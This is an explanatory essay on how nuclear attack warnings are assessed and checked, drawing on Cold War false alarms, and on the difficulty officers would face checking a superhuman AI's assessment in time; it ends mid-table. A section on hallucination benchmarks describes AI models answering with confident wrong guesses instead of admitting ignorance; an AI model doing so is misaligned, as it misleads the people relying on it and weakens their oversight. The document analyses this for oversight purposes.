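# Nuclear Warning Assessments by Superhuman AI That Officers Cannot Check

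## How a nuclear attack warning is assessed and checked today

A warning assessment is a judgment, stated with a level of confidence, on whether a nuclear attack is under way or being prepared. Nuclear-armed states make these judgments within nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a government warns its nuclear forces and gives them orders. A false alarm, which reports an attack that does not exist, could at worst lead a government to start a nuclear war by mistake. If an assessment misses a real attack, the government loses the minutes it was counting on to save its forces and leaders.

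Computers have helped assess warnings of nuclear attack for decades, and artificial intelligence (AI) could do much more of this work. An AI system might eventually judge the signs of attack more accurately than the officers who receive its assessment, but they could not confirm it before a decision was due. No government has disclosed such a system, so any discussion of it is partly speculative. More is known about the procedures officers follow now, at least in the United States, where Congress and the archives have made much of the record public.

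A warning can be tactical, meaning that an attack has begun, or strategic, meaning that someone is preparing one. Tactical warning comes mainly from satellites and radar, and strategic warning mainly from intelligence. US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, described strategic warning in a 2011 instruction as notice that hostilities may be imminent, arriving anywhere from minutes to days or longer beforehand. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, objects that this wording conflates the two kinds, although tactical warning works on a scale of minutes and strategic warning on a scale of hours and days. Tactical warning is also easier to check, because a missile in flight gives off heat and reflects radio waves, so a second instrument can look for it, whereas an analyst has to infer an intention to attack from behaviour.

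### From launch to the president

The fullest public description of the American tactical warning chain is more than forty years old. It appears in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation of two false alarms that June. In the first stage, infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor, and computers compare its signature with those of earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat, so a system sensitive enough to catch every launch also produces a stream of false detections.

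The data go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian command that assesses attacks on the continent. Much of the work that follows is done by telephone. NORAD's command director contacts sensor sites around the world, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), while the Pentagon's National Military Command Center opens a conference with NORAD and the Strategic Air Command, which at that time ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The operator of a Pave Paws radar, a type built to detect missiles launched from submarines, passes on the data and says how far he or she trusts the report. NORAD then states its level of confidence that an attack is under way. Writers on the system usually give the levels as no, medium and high confidence.

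Radar should pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch and intercontinental missiles several minutes later. It confirms the track and predicts where the warheads will land.

Meanwhile, more senior people can join the conference. Duty officers hold a missile display conference on any detection that needs discussion. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences of this kind in 1979, more than four a day, and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and commanders take first steps to help their forces survive. The senators found four of these in 1979 and 1980. The final level is the missile attack conference, where the president would hear the assessment and have to choose a response.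 Nobody had convened one by the time the senators reported.

The 2011 instruction, as Hayes summarises it, keeps this outline. Under it, Strategic Command divides the work into detection (picking a launch out of the background noise), discrimination (working out whether the launch threatens the United States or its allies) and notification (sending the results to command centers). NORAD's commander still assesses attacks on North America. Newer orders may have replaced the instruction.

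No government publishes a minute-by-minute schedule of these steps. Public timelines are reconstructions from declassified papers and memoirs, and most of their figures are old. The flight time below comes from Hart and Goldwater. The sensor times and the president's share of the time come from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. The best source on the length of a threat assessment conference is William Odom, military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom timed one conference at seven minutes (*Daily Report Item*, 1978) and another at five (*Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, 1980).

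| Step, for a land-based Soviet missile | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Within the first 5 minutes of flight |
| NORAD calls the sensor sites and a display conference opens | Immediately after detection |
| Northern radars pick up the missile | About 15 minutes into the flight |
| Threat assessment conference | 5 to 7 minutes, overlapping with the steps above |
| President decides | 3 to 7 minutes |
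| Warheads arrive | About 30 minutes after launch |

The president has so little time to decide because launch on warning, launching before the attacking warheads arrive, also requires time for the briefing, the order and the launch. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast leaves even less time. One early radar system gave only three to seven minutes of warning of such an attack. Hart and Goldwater added that submarine missiles could destroy much of the warning system, so officers might have all their sensors and command posts for only part of the attack.

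### What an officer can check

An independent check tests an assessment without relying on the system that produced it. The main one in missile warning is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. An infrared satellite detects heat, while a radar detects radio waves reflected by solid objects. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may resemble a rocket motor in satellite data, but it produces no radar echo. Radar can also pick up falling space debris, which has no burning motor for the satellite to detect.

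Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree makes a false alarm much less likely, but only if their errors are unrelated. As an invented example, suppose that each kind falsely but convincingly showed a raid on one night in a thousand. If the errors were unrelated, both would do so on the same night about once in a million nights. This calculation fails if both streams of data pass through one faulty computer on their way to the officer. Air & Space Forces Magazine described an exception to the rule for early and substantial evidence from a single source.

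Agreement between sensors can matter even when they are of the same type. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) described an alarm on the morning it happened, 3 October 1979. One of three West Coast radars indicated, with high confidence, that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Under the procedures, the duty officer at the Pentagon should have brought in Brzezinski and the defense secretary. The officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. Hart and Goldwater later attributed the alarm to a rocket body falling out of low orbit.

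Odom found the experience chilling. He had listened to NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and wondered what to do with the four or five minutes left. He added that a few weeks earlier, another radar had also reported a track with high confidence. The report was accurate, but the radar was tracking an object falling from orbit, so high confidence in a detection does not establish that an attack is under way.

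An officer can also ask whether the sensors are working. Strategic Command's instruction rates each type of sensor green if it covers at least 75 percent of the threat area, yellow if it covers from 25 to just under 75 percent, and red below that. If the radars show nothing, that is good evidence against a raid when they are rated green but hardly any evidence when they are rated red.

Officers also consider where missiles are detected and where they would land. In the June 1978 alarm, the first report came from a radar near the end of the warning sequence. Other sensors should have detected a real missile first, so Odom judged an attack very unlikely from the start. In March 1980, Soviet forces fired missiles from the Kuril Islands, and the possible landing area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended after five minutes, once the impact points turned out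 to be on the Kamchatka peninsula, in Soviet territory.

Officers used several of these tests together on 3 June 1980. At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, the display at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. It then cleared, and after a while it showed intercontinental missiles, while the Pentagon's display showed something else. A faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment was writing the digit 2 at random into messages that should have contained zeros. Bomber crews started their engines, but within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater recorded three reasons: the sensors themselves showed no missiles, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were seeing different things. The whole incident lasted about 30 minutes, according to the Department of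 Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The senators worried about whether the same officers could have handled a real attack during that time.

The least technical factor an officer can consider is the political situation. During the Cold War, a surprise attack seemed unlikely in quiet times, and that counted against any sudden warning. Agahi (2026) argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether the launch is a threat. But context is least useful in a grave crisis, when officers most need it, because an attack then looks plausible and the reasoning that would dismiss a false alarm in calm weeks would support it instead.

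### The false alarm of 9 November 1979

The false alarm of 9 November 1979 was a harder test of the checks, because the attack on the screens looked convincing. Software that simulated a Soviet attack was running in a test on NORAD's computers, and the simulated attack appeared on the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and the story still circulates, but according to the National Security Archive, the way the simulation reached the live display was not that simple.

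In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, Wright (2015) writes that the operators saw what looked like an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles. They could not have recognized the false alarm from the pattern of the attack, because planners had designed the scenario to be realistic.

Officers exposed the false alarm by comparing it with sensor data. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the event to Carter in a memorandum that Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded to Brzezinski twelve days later. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was spurious and properly began alerting others. But the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received data directly from sensors, bypassing NORAD's computers. In less than sixty seconds, officers there noticed discrepancies. NORAD's display showed more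 than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars showed none and the warning satellites showed no launches, though both systems were working normally. A threat assessment conference ruled the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. Nobody convened a missile attack conference or told the president. The State Department's *National Security Policy* records that Carter wrote on his copy of the memorandum that Brown should have reported the mistake to him immediately.

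Other accounts of the same alarm give different times. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that NORAD needed only three minutes to recognise and correct the error. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes, and eight minutes passed before NORAD said it was confident that no strategic attack was under way. A National Security Archive headline also gives eight minutes, with 1,400 missiles on the screens, but states that NORAD concluded an attack *was* under way, probably because the word "no" was left out. Much of the disagreement could be explained if the writers were timing different events, with the first doubts within one minute, the end of the test data at three, the conference's ruling before six and NORAD's formal statement at eight. This is an inference, and the sources may simply conflict over the gap between six and eight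 minutes.

A better-known story may be about a different alarm. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recounted in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 collection dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better because that alarm began in the small hours and a fault writing 2s in place of zeros would produce a number like 2,200. If the calls were made in June, they are not evidence of how quickly officers recognized the November alarm as false.

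The sources also disagree about how far the military reacted. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the latter without the president. Kimball writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no US nuclear force had raised its alert level. Brown had the reports, but he was also reassuring the president about a system he was responsible for. Carter's deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, called the explanation an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and complained that nobody could tell from it what had happened.

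Even on Brown's account, the outcome depended partly on circumstances. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has argued that an alarm like this could have gone worse if Soviet missile tests had taken place at the same time, or if relations with Moscow had been more strained. During such tests, the satellites would have detected real launches.

### Where AI stands in the chain in 2026

The current American system is semi-automated. According to Agahi, software detects and tracks possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the defense contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. Such a filter would greatly reduce the false alarms operators see, but it could occasionally discard a real missile.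 Agahi also mentions AI that would detect a failing sensor from unusual patterns in its readings, and AI that would compare a launch's infrared signature with earlier ones. The satellite system already made a simpler version of that comparison in 1980.

In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a more ambitious system, a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the software should combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds with classified intelligence reports, and produce alerts with confidence scores. It should show results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. The unit hopes it will find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". Its alerts could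 go to an analyst who takes part in each decision, to a person who only supervises, or directly into automated processes.

The plan concerns space and missile threats. Peck describes it in the context of missile defense and does not link it to the assessment that would reach a president. It still shows which way the technology is going, and it would combine the sensor data behind tactical warning with the intelligence behind strategic warning, which the warning system has mostly kept separate.

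In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that the Pentagon's use of AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. They name cybersecurity for NC3 as one area where work continues. They also note that China and the United States agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. The pressure to automate will probably still grow. Hayes reports that crews at the Colorado base that runs the warning satellites see six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift, while combatants in recent wars have fired hundreds in a day.

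In 1979 and 1980 officers caught the errors by comparing raw satellite and radar data with NORAD's processed picture. Data-fusion software combines the data before the officer sees anything. This may not matter much while the separate feeds stay on the screen and the officer judges them better than the software does. But suppose the system draws on faint correlations among thousands of signals and is right more often than the officer. If the radar then shows nothing, the alert might be false, or the system might have already taken the radar into account and have good grounds to discount it. Nobody could retrace the assessment in the time available, so the officer could not tell which.

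## What it means to be better on average but uncheckable in one case

Suppose that an AI system has assessed thousands of past warnings and has been right more often than any officer. That record describes many cases, but the officer on duty tonight wants to know whether a single assessment is true. The record is a good reason to expect that it is, but it is not an independent check, because the record would be the same whether tonight's assessment were right or wrong. A radar search for the missile is an independent check because its result depends on whether the missile is there.

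A system can be better than people on average and still be easy to check. A computer works out where a missile will land far better than any person could, and a second computer can redo the calculation in a moment. A rumor from a single informant, on the other hand, may be unreliable and impossible to check. The difficulty arises when people have good reason to trust a system in general but no way to test it in the case before them.

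The invented table below sorts 1,000 alerts by what caused them and counts how often an officer and a system judged them correctly.

| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Officer right | System right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile tests and space launches | 600 | 560 | 597 |
| Sunlight, fires and falling debris | 390 | 360 | 388 |
| Exercise data on the live display | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| All alerts | 1,000 | 929 | 987 |

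The system is the better choice on total errors, with 13 to the officer's 71, but eight of its 13 errors come from the ten alerts that exercise data caused. In at least seven of those ten, the officer is right and the system is wrong, perhaps because the officer telephones a radar site and asks what is on the screen.

An officer who knew that exercise data had caused tonight's alert would know the alert was false and ignore the 98.7 percent average. Usually the officer has only a hint, such as knowing that someone is testing software on the warning computers. One case belongs to many groups with different success rates, and the officer cannot tell from the record alone which group to use. Statisticians call this the reference class problem.

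The exercise row resembles the false alarm of November 1979. Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken that alarm for a real attack, because a realistic exercise supplies all the sensor data that an attack would. Someone had to look outside the data to find the error. Lin's claim is probably too strong for 1979, because an AI connected directly to the satellites and radars might have noticed the mismatch with the exercise data as fast as the officers did. But his argument does apply to a system that receives only the contaminated data.

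### The claims inside a warning

A warning of attack combines several claims, and some are much easier to check than others. The times below are for a land-based missile with a flight of about 30 minutes.

| Claim | What could confirm it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Something was launched | A second satellite that detects the heat, then a radar echo | About 5 minutes for heat, 15 for radar |
| It is heading here | A radar track and a projected impact point | About 15 minutes, with a rough direction earlier |
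| It is an attack and not a test or accident | Notice of a test, the number of missiles and their targets, an explanation from the other government | Before launch if there was notice, otherwise perhaps only at impact |
| More will follow | Further launches, or intelligence about forces that have not yet fired | Only as events unfold |

Officers can test the claims about launch and direction with another instrument, and analysts can later compare the projected impact point with where the missile came down. Warning crews see missiles on every shift, so a system could build a track record on both claims. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, defended AI in nuclear warning largely on these grounds in a debate that Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* covered in January 2025. She argued that if software can classify a launch and work out its flight path faster, the president has more time to decide.

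Whether the launch is an attack depends on what people in another government intended and whether their equipment worked as intended. A missile fired by accident follows the same path as one fired on purpose, and neither infrared satellites nor radars can distinguish a nuclear warhead from a conventional one. The number of missiles helps, since hundreds on course for command centers would be very hard to explain as an accident, but a single missile is much more ambiguous. An announcement of a test also helps, although a government planning a surprise attack could announce a test as cover.

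The claim that more missiles will follow is a prediction, and the other side's leader may not have decided yet whether to launch them. The prediction matters a great deal because the main reason to answer a single missile at once is fear that a larger attack will follow.

A single confidence figure hides which of these claims is weak. Suppose a system puts the chance of a real launch at 99 percent, the chance that a real launch is heading here at 98 percent, and the chance that a missile heading here is an attack at 70 percent. The chance of an attack is the product of the three:

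0.99 × 0.98 × 0.70 ≈ 0.68

The system is therefore 97 percent confident of an incoming missile but only 68 percent confident of an attack. An officer who hears "high confidence" could take it to mean either. If the system reported the three figures separately, the officer could check the first two against the radars and would know that the third was an inference about intentions.

### Three reasons why nobody can check

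People may be unable to check an assessment because they cannot perceive the cues behind it. A system might infer preparations for an attack from tiny shifts in the timing of thousands of radio signals, none of which means anything to an analyst. Lin notes that an advanced machine-learning system stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers, and that a person who examines them generally cannot extract an intelligible rule. More time at the console would not help. Researchers could test the cue on past cases to see how often it preceded a launch, but that would give them another average and would not show whether the current assessment is correct.

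Sometimes people could understand every piece of the evidence, but there is too much of it to read in time. If an assessment draws on 10,000 readings and an analyst needs ten seconds for each, reading them all takes almost 28 hours. In five minutes the analyst gets through 30. Because time is the only obstacle, the analyst could check the assessment thoroughly afterward but could check very little of it during the warning.

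The remaining obstacle is that officers may not be able to confirm whether a warning is correct until impact. No explanation or extra staff can let them find out sooner, and the system has no earlier confirmation either. With strategic warning, they may never find out. If a system warns that an adversary is preparing to attack, the government puts its forces on alert, and no attack follows, the warning may have been false or the alert may have deterred the attack. An analyst who later scores the system's record cannot be sure whether to count that warning as correct.

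These obstacles can occur together, and specialists have singled out the combination of time pressure and uncheckable outputs as a concern. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop of 30 people from nuclear and AI policy. Presenters were less concerned about AI outputs that people can validate without time pressure than about outputs that support a rapid decision and that people cannot validate. The workshop also concluded that AI is riskiest where the stakes are high, data about real events are scarce and human oversight is less feasible.

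This was expert opinion, and the workshop did not measure the risk. Participants also considered early warning one of the lower-stakes uses of AI, but they were thinking of older, rule-based software that merges data streams. A system that outperformed officers for reasons they could not follow would fit the workshop's description of the riskier kind of AI.

### Proofs that a program can check

People can sometimes check an answer that they cannot understand. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results from an internal AI model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in the theory of computation. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the conjecture is roughly that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even when a poor approximation is enough.

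In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward proving the conjecture for many years. She found the paper impossible to read without help from AI and called part of its construction "alien craziness". People can still check the proof without understanding it, because it comes with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify.

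In Lean, the theorem and every step of its proof must be written in a formal notation. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The test doesn't require insight into why the proof works, and it is the same whether a professor or an AI found the proof. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture they meant, but that statement is far shorter than the proof.

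Some of the other results in the release had no Lean version. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the model's documentation warned that some of these "could have issues". Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release and repaired 14 because of a sign error. The model's general ability was a good reason to take all the manuscripts seriously, but readers could not use it to identify which ones contained the error. A formal check can determine whether a single proof is correct, whatever the quality of the rest.

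Formal checking cannot fully verify a warning assessment. A program might verify that a conclusion follows from the recorded sensor data, but not that real missiles produced the data. In November 1979, someone could have reasoned faultlessly from NORAD's display that the Soviet Union was attacking, although it was not. Formal checking could still help with pure calculations, such as projecting a radar track to its impact point, but there are no agreed axioms from which to derive a foreign leader's intentions.

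### What could show that a system is better

A government could test a warning system on stored data, on simulated attacks and on the launches that its satellites detect every day. It would learn most about false alarms from the everyday launches, but the evidence would build up slowly. If a system has an independent probability *p* of raising a false alarm at each harmless launch, it gets through *n* of them without a false alarm with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* launches without a false alarm, the government could therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the false alarm rate is below about 3/*n* per launch.

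NORAD held 1,544 routine conferences in 1979. If a system had judged the events behind all of them without raising a false alarm, the test would have put its false-alarm rate below about one in 500 events. At that rate, it could still raise three false alarms a year. The government would need about 300 years without a false alarm to show, from such events alone, that the system would raise fewer than one a century. Simulations and stored data provide cases much faster, but they count as evidence only to the extent that they resemble the events the system will face.

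No country has ever launched nuclear missiles at another, so there are no real cases from which to estimate how often a system would miss such an attack. Paul Scharre, who opposed Mineiro in the 2025 debate, argued that a system with a good peacetime record might fail in a crisis because the conditions would be unlike anything in its training data.

The nearest public evidence on strategic warning comes from forecasting contests, where people and AI systems put probabilities on future events. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, the forecasting site's seasonal contest. No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The contest has only about fifty questions, such as whether the United States will attack Iran, and Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026)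 warns that luck plays a large part. Humans finished first and second in the previous cup, and an AI finished third.

Metaculus also compares teams, and the result was closer to a draw. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals individually finished ahead of every bot.

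The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, using another set of questions to compare AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) considers language models close to the best human forecasters, a year after writing that they could not compete. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but Wilson's results support the same conclusion. None of this yet establishes the clear superiority that a superhuman warning system would need.

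### From public events to secret intentions

A forecasting contest needs questions whose answers become public, usually within weeks or months, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes. An adversary's plan for a surprise attack may stay secret for decades. A government preparing an attack would also hide its preparations and might stage false ones elsewhere, whereas voters in an election do not coordinate to fool a prediction system. If the government discovered which cues the system relied on, it could change them, and accuracy on past cases would then be a poor guide to accuracy on the next.

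Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that forecasting contests consist of short-term questions. It adds that an AI anchored to prediction markets will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the news does not justify the change. There might be no informed market to follow for a secret attack.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions, but says it is still unclear how well AI does on other kinds. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. A government in a crisis needs answers to conditional questions, such as whether the adversary will launch if the government's bombers take off.

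Forecasters who do well overall can also do badly on some subjects. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. Events with a 5 percent chance do sometimes happen, so this one case is weak evidence, but Alexander reports that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

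There may also be limits that no forecaster can pass. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of an Economist article, treats whether such limits exist as the key question. If a leader has not yet decided whether to attack, even a perfect reading of every available signal might leave it uncertain whether an attack will come.

### Confidence and admitting ignorance

When officers cannot check an assessment, its stated confidence matters more. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so of a hundred assessments made with 90 percent confidence, about ninety should prove true. Calibration is another average, so it does not identify which ten or so are wrong. A well-calibrated system can also be useless. A system that put the chance of attack at one in 100,000 every night might be perfectly calibrated over the long run, but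 it would give the same figure on the night of an attack.

A system should also decline to answer when it lacks the evidence. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, penalises wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance. The firm argued that ordinary tests encourage models to attempt every question because they have no penalty for errors. When AA-Omniscience was released, all but three of the models tested were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

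When a model doesn't answer a question correctly, it has either guessed wrong or declined to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of these cases in which the model guessed. In late October 2026 the firm reported a rate of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and in November it reported 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 40, the first model answers 59 percent wrongly and leaves the rest unanswered. That is about 24 wrong answers, so 72 percent of all its answers are right. The second model answers only 4 percent of the 40 wrongly, or about two questions, so 97 percent of its answers are right. An answer from the second model therefore deserves far more trust, even though both models answer the same number of questions correctly.

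A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model knows much. A model that declined every question would never guess, but it would be useless. On one 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent, while the most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67 percent of the questions correctly.

Published rates also depend on who measures them and how. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for the earlier GPT-6 Astra and found that the hallucination rate OpenAI reported had changed from 4.2 to 2 percent within hours. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance.

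These rates come from general-knowledge questions, so they do not predict how a specialized missile-warning system would behave. But they do show that a developer can improve a model's accuracy without making it equally good at recognizing what it does not know. In a warning center, "cannot tell" would be a useful answer because it would send officers back to the radars and the telephone. Officers might be unable to tell a confident guess from a well-founded assessment, so a government would have to test for guessing separately before putting such a system on duty.

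## When a less accurate officer still improves the decision

An officer who is right less often than the system can still improve the decision, depending on what the officer knows that the system doesn't. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people and instruments pick out faint signals, offers a way to work out when the officer's opinion helps. It treats the system and the officer as two detectors that each look at an alert and report either "attack" or "no attack".

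Each detector has a hit rate, which is the share of real attacks it reports, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless alerts it reports as attacks. In an illustrative example, one alert in 1,000 comes from a real attack. The system has a hit rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01. The officer makes each kind of error ten times as often, with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10.

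### How each report changes the odds

Before either detector reports, the odds of an attack are 1 to 999. A report of an attack multiplies these odds by the detector's hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate. For the system, that is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99:

(1/999) × 99 ≈ 0.099

These odds are about 1 to 10, or a 9 percent chance of attack. Although the system is right 99 percent of the time, the alarm is probably false because harmless alerts are much more common than attacks.

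Suppose that the officer's errors are independent of the system's, so that the officer is no more likely to be wrong when the system is wrong. The officer's report then makes a large difference to the estimated chance of attack, even though the officer is less accurate than the system. If the officer also reports an attack, the odds rise by a factor of 0.90 / 0.10 = 9, and the chance of attack becomes 47 percent. If the officer reports no attack, the odds fall by the same factor, and the chance drops to 1.1 percent.

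*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example with the same starting odds. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases of a disease and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy patients. One flag means a 6.5 percent chance of disease, while two independent flags mean an 83.1 percent chance.

### When the officer's view adds nothing

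Without the assumption of independence, the officer's report multiplies the odds by this ratio:

(chance of that report if the attack is real) / (chance of that report if the alert is harmless)

Both chances refer only to alerts that the system assessed in the same way. If the ratio is 1, the officer's report leaves the odds unchanged, and deferring to the system is rational. This happens when the system's assessment already includes everything the officer knows about the alert. Even when the ratio differs from 1, the report matters only if it moves the odds enough to change the decision.

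The statistician David Blackwell developed a related idea in the 1950s. One source is sufficient for another if someone could imitate the second's reports by adding random errors to the first's. By Blackwell's theorem, this is true exactly when every rational decision-maker would do at least as well with the first source as with the second, whatever the decision (*Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, 2026).

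In the example, the system is sufficient for the officer, because a machine that repeated the system's report 90.8 percent of the time and reversed it at random the rest of the time would match the officer's hit rate of 0.90 and false-alarm rate of 0.10. The machine's reports would add no information for anyone who had seen the system's, whereas an independent officer's report changes the odds ninefold.

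A government can therefore use Blackwell's comparison to choose which source to keep if it can have only one. If it has both, it also needs to know whether the officer has different evidence, which it cannot learn from the two detectors' separate error rates. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, worked out when one source is more valuable than another regardless of what else the user can consult. Each report from the more valuable source must either settle the question or contain the other source's report. To meet this condition, a warning system that was ever uncertain would have to take in everything the officer's view was based on, such as what a radar operator had just said on the telephone.

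Emergency medicine provides evidence that less accurate experts can add information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) studied 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors correctly chose whether to admit or discharge them 55 percent of the time. A simple rule based on a standard risk score would have been right 60 percent of the time and caught almost as many of the serious cases.

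The score uses nine facts about a patient. The researchers paired patients who matched on all nine and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors had known nothing useful beyond those facts, the swaps should have removed about as many errors as they added. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps added errors and only two removed them. Doctors can, for example, ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score ignores. But the score is crude, and experts would probably have much less to add to a superhuman system's assessments.

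### Requiring both to agree

The simplest way to use the officer's view is to treat an attack as real only if both detectors report it, which gives the officer a veto. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call this rule "diagnostic skepticism". If the errors are independent, the joint rates are:

Hit rate: 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891

False-alarm rate: 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001

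Requiring reports from both detectors cuts false alarms tenfold but raises missed attacks from 1 percent to about 11 percent. Accepting a report from either detector would miss only one attack in 1,000 but raise false alarms to 10.9 percent.

In a hypothetical set of a million alerts, 1,000 come from real attacks, an unrealistic number chosen to simplify the arithmetic. The system reports 990 of the attacks and raises 9,990 false alarms. The officer vetoes 99 of the real attacks and 8,991 of the false alarms. If the government would otherwise launch on every report from the system, the veto prevents about 91 false launches for each real attack it vetoes.

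The veto therefore lowers the average harm over many alerts unless a missed attack does more than about 91 times as much harm as a false launch. Here, the harm from a missed attack means the extra harm from not launching before the warheads arrive. That harm is much smaller if the government's forces can survive and respond later.

The government does better never to launch on warning if a missed attack is less than about 1.1 times as bad as a false launch, because when both detectors report an attack, 999 of the reports are false and 891 are true. If a missed attack is between 1.1 and 91 times as bad, requiring agreement is better than either never launching on warning or launching on the system's report alone.

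### When the officer shares the system's errors

Now suppose the officer agrees with 80 percent of the system's false alarms, perhaps because both rely on the same processed data. The officer still has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, and confirms 90 percent of the attacks the system reports. But the joint false-alarm rate falls only to 0.008. In the million alerts, the veto now stops 1,998 false alarms and still blocks 99 correct warnings of real attacks, so the threshold drops from about 91 to about 20.

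The table compares four second opinions. The last column shows how much harm a missed attack must do, as a multiple of the harm from a false launch, for the agreement rule to be the best of the three policies.

| Second opinion | False alarms vetoed, of 9,990 | Real attacks vetoed, of 990 | Chance of attack if both report it | Cost ratio at which requiring agreement is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
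| Officer with rates 0.90 and 0.10, independent errors | 8,991 | 99 | 47% | 1.1 to 91 |
| Officer with rates 0.80 and 0.20, independent errors | 7,992 | 198 | 28% | 2.5 to 40 |
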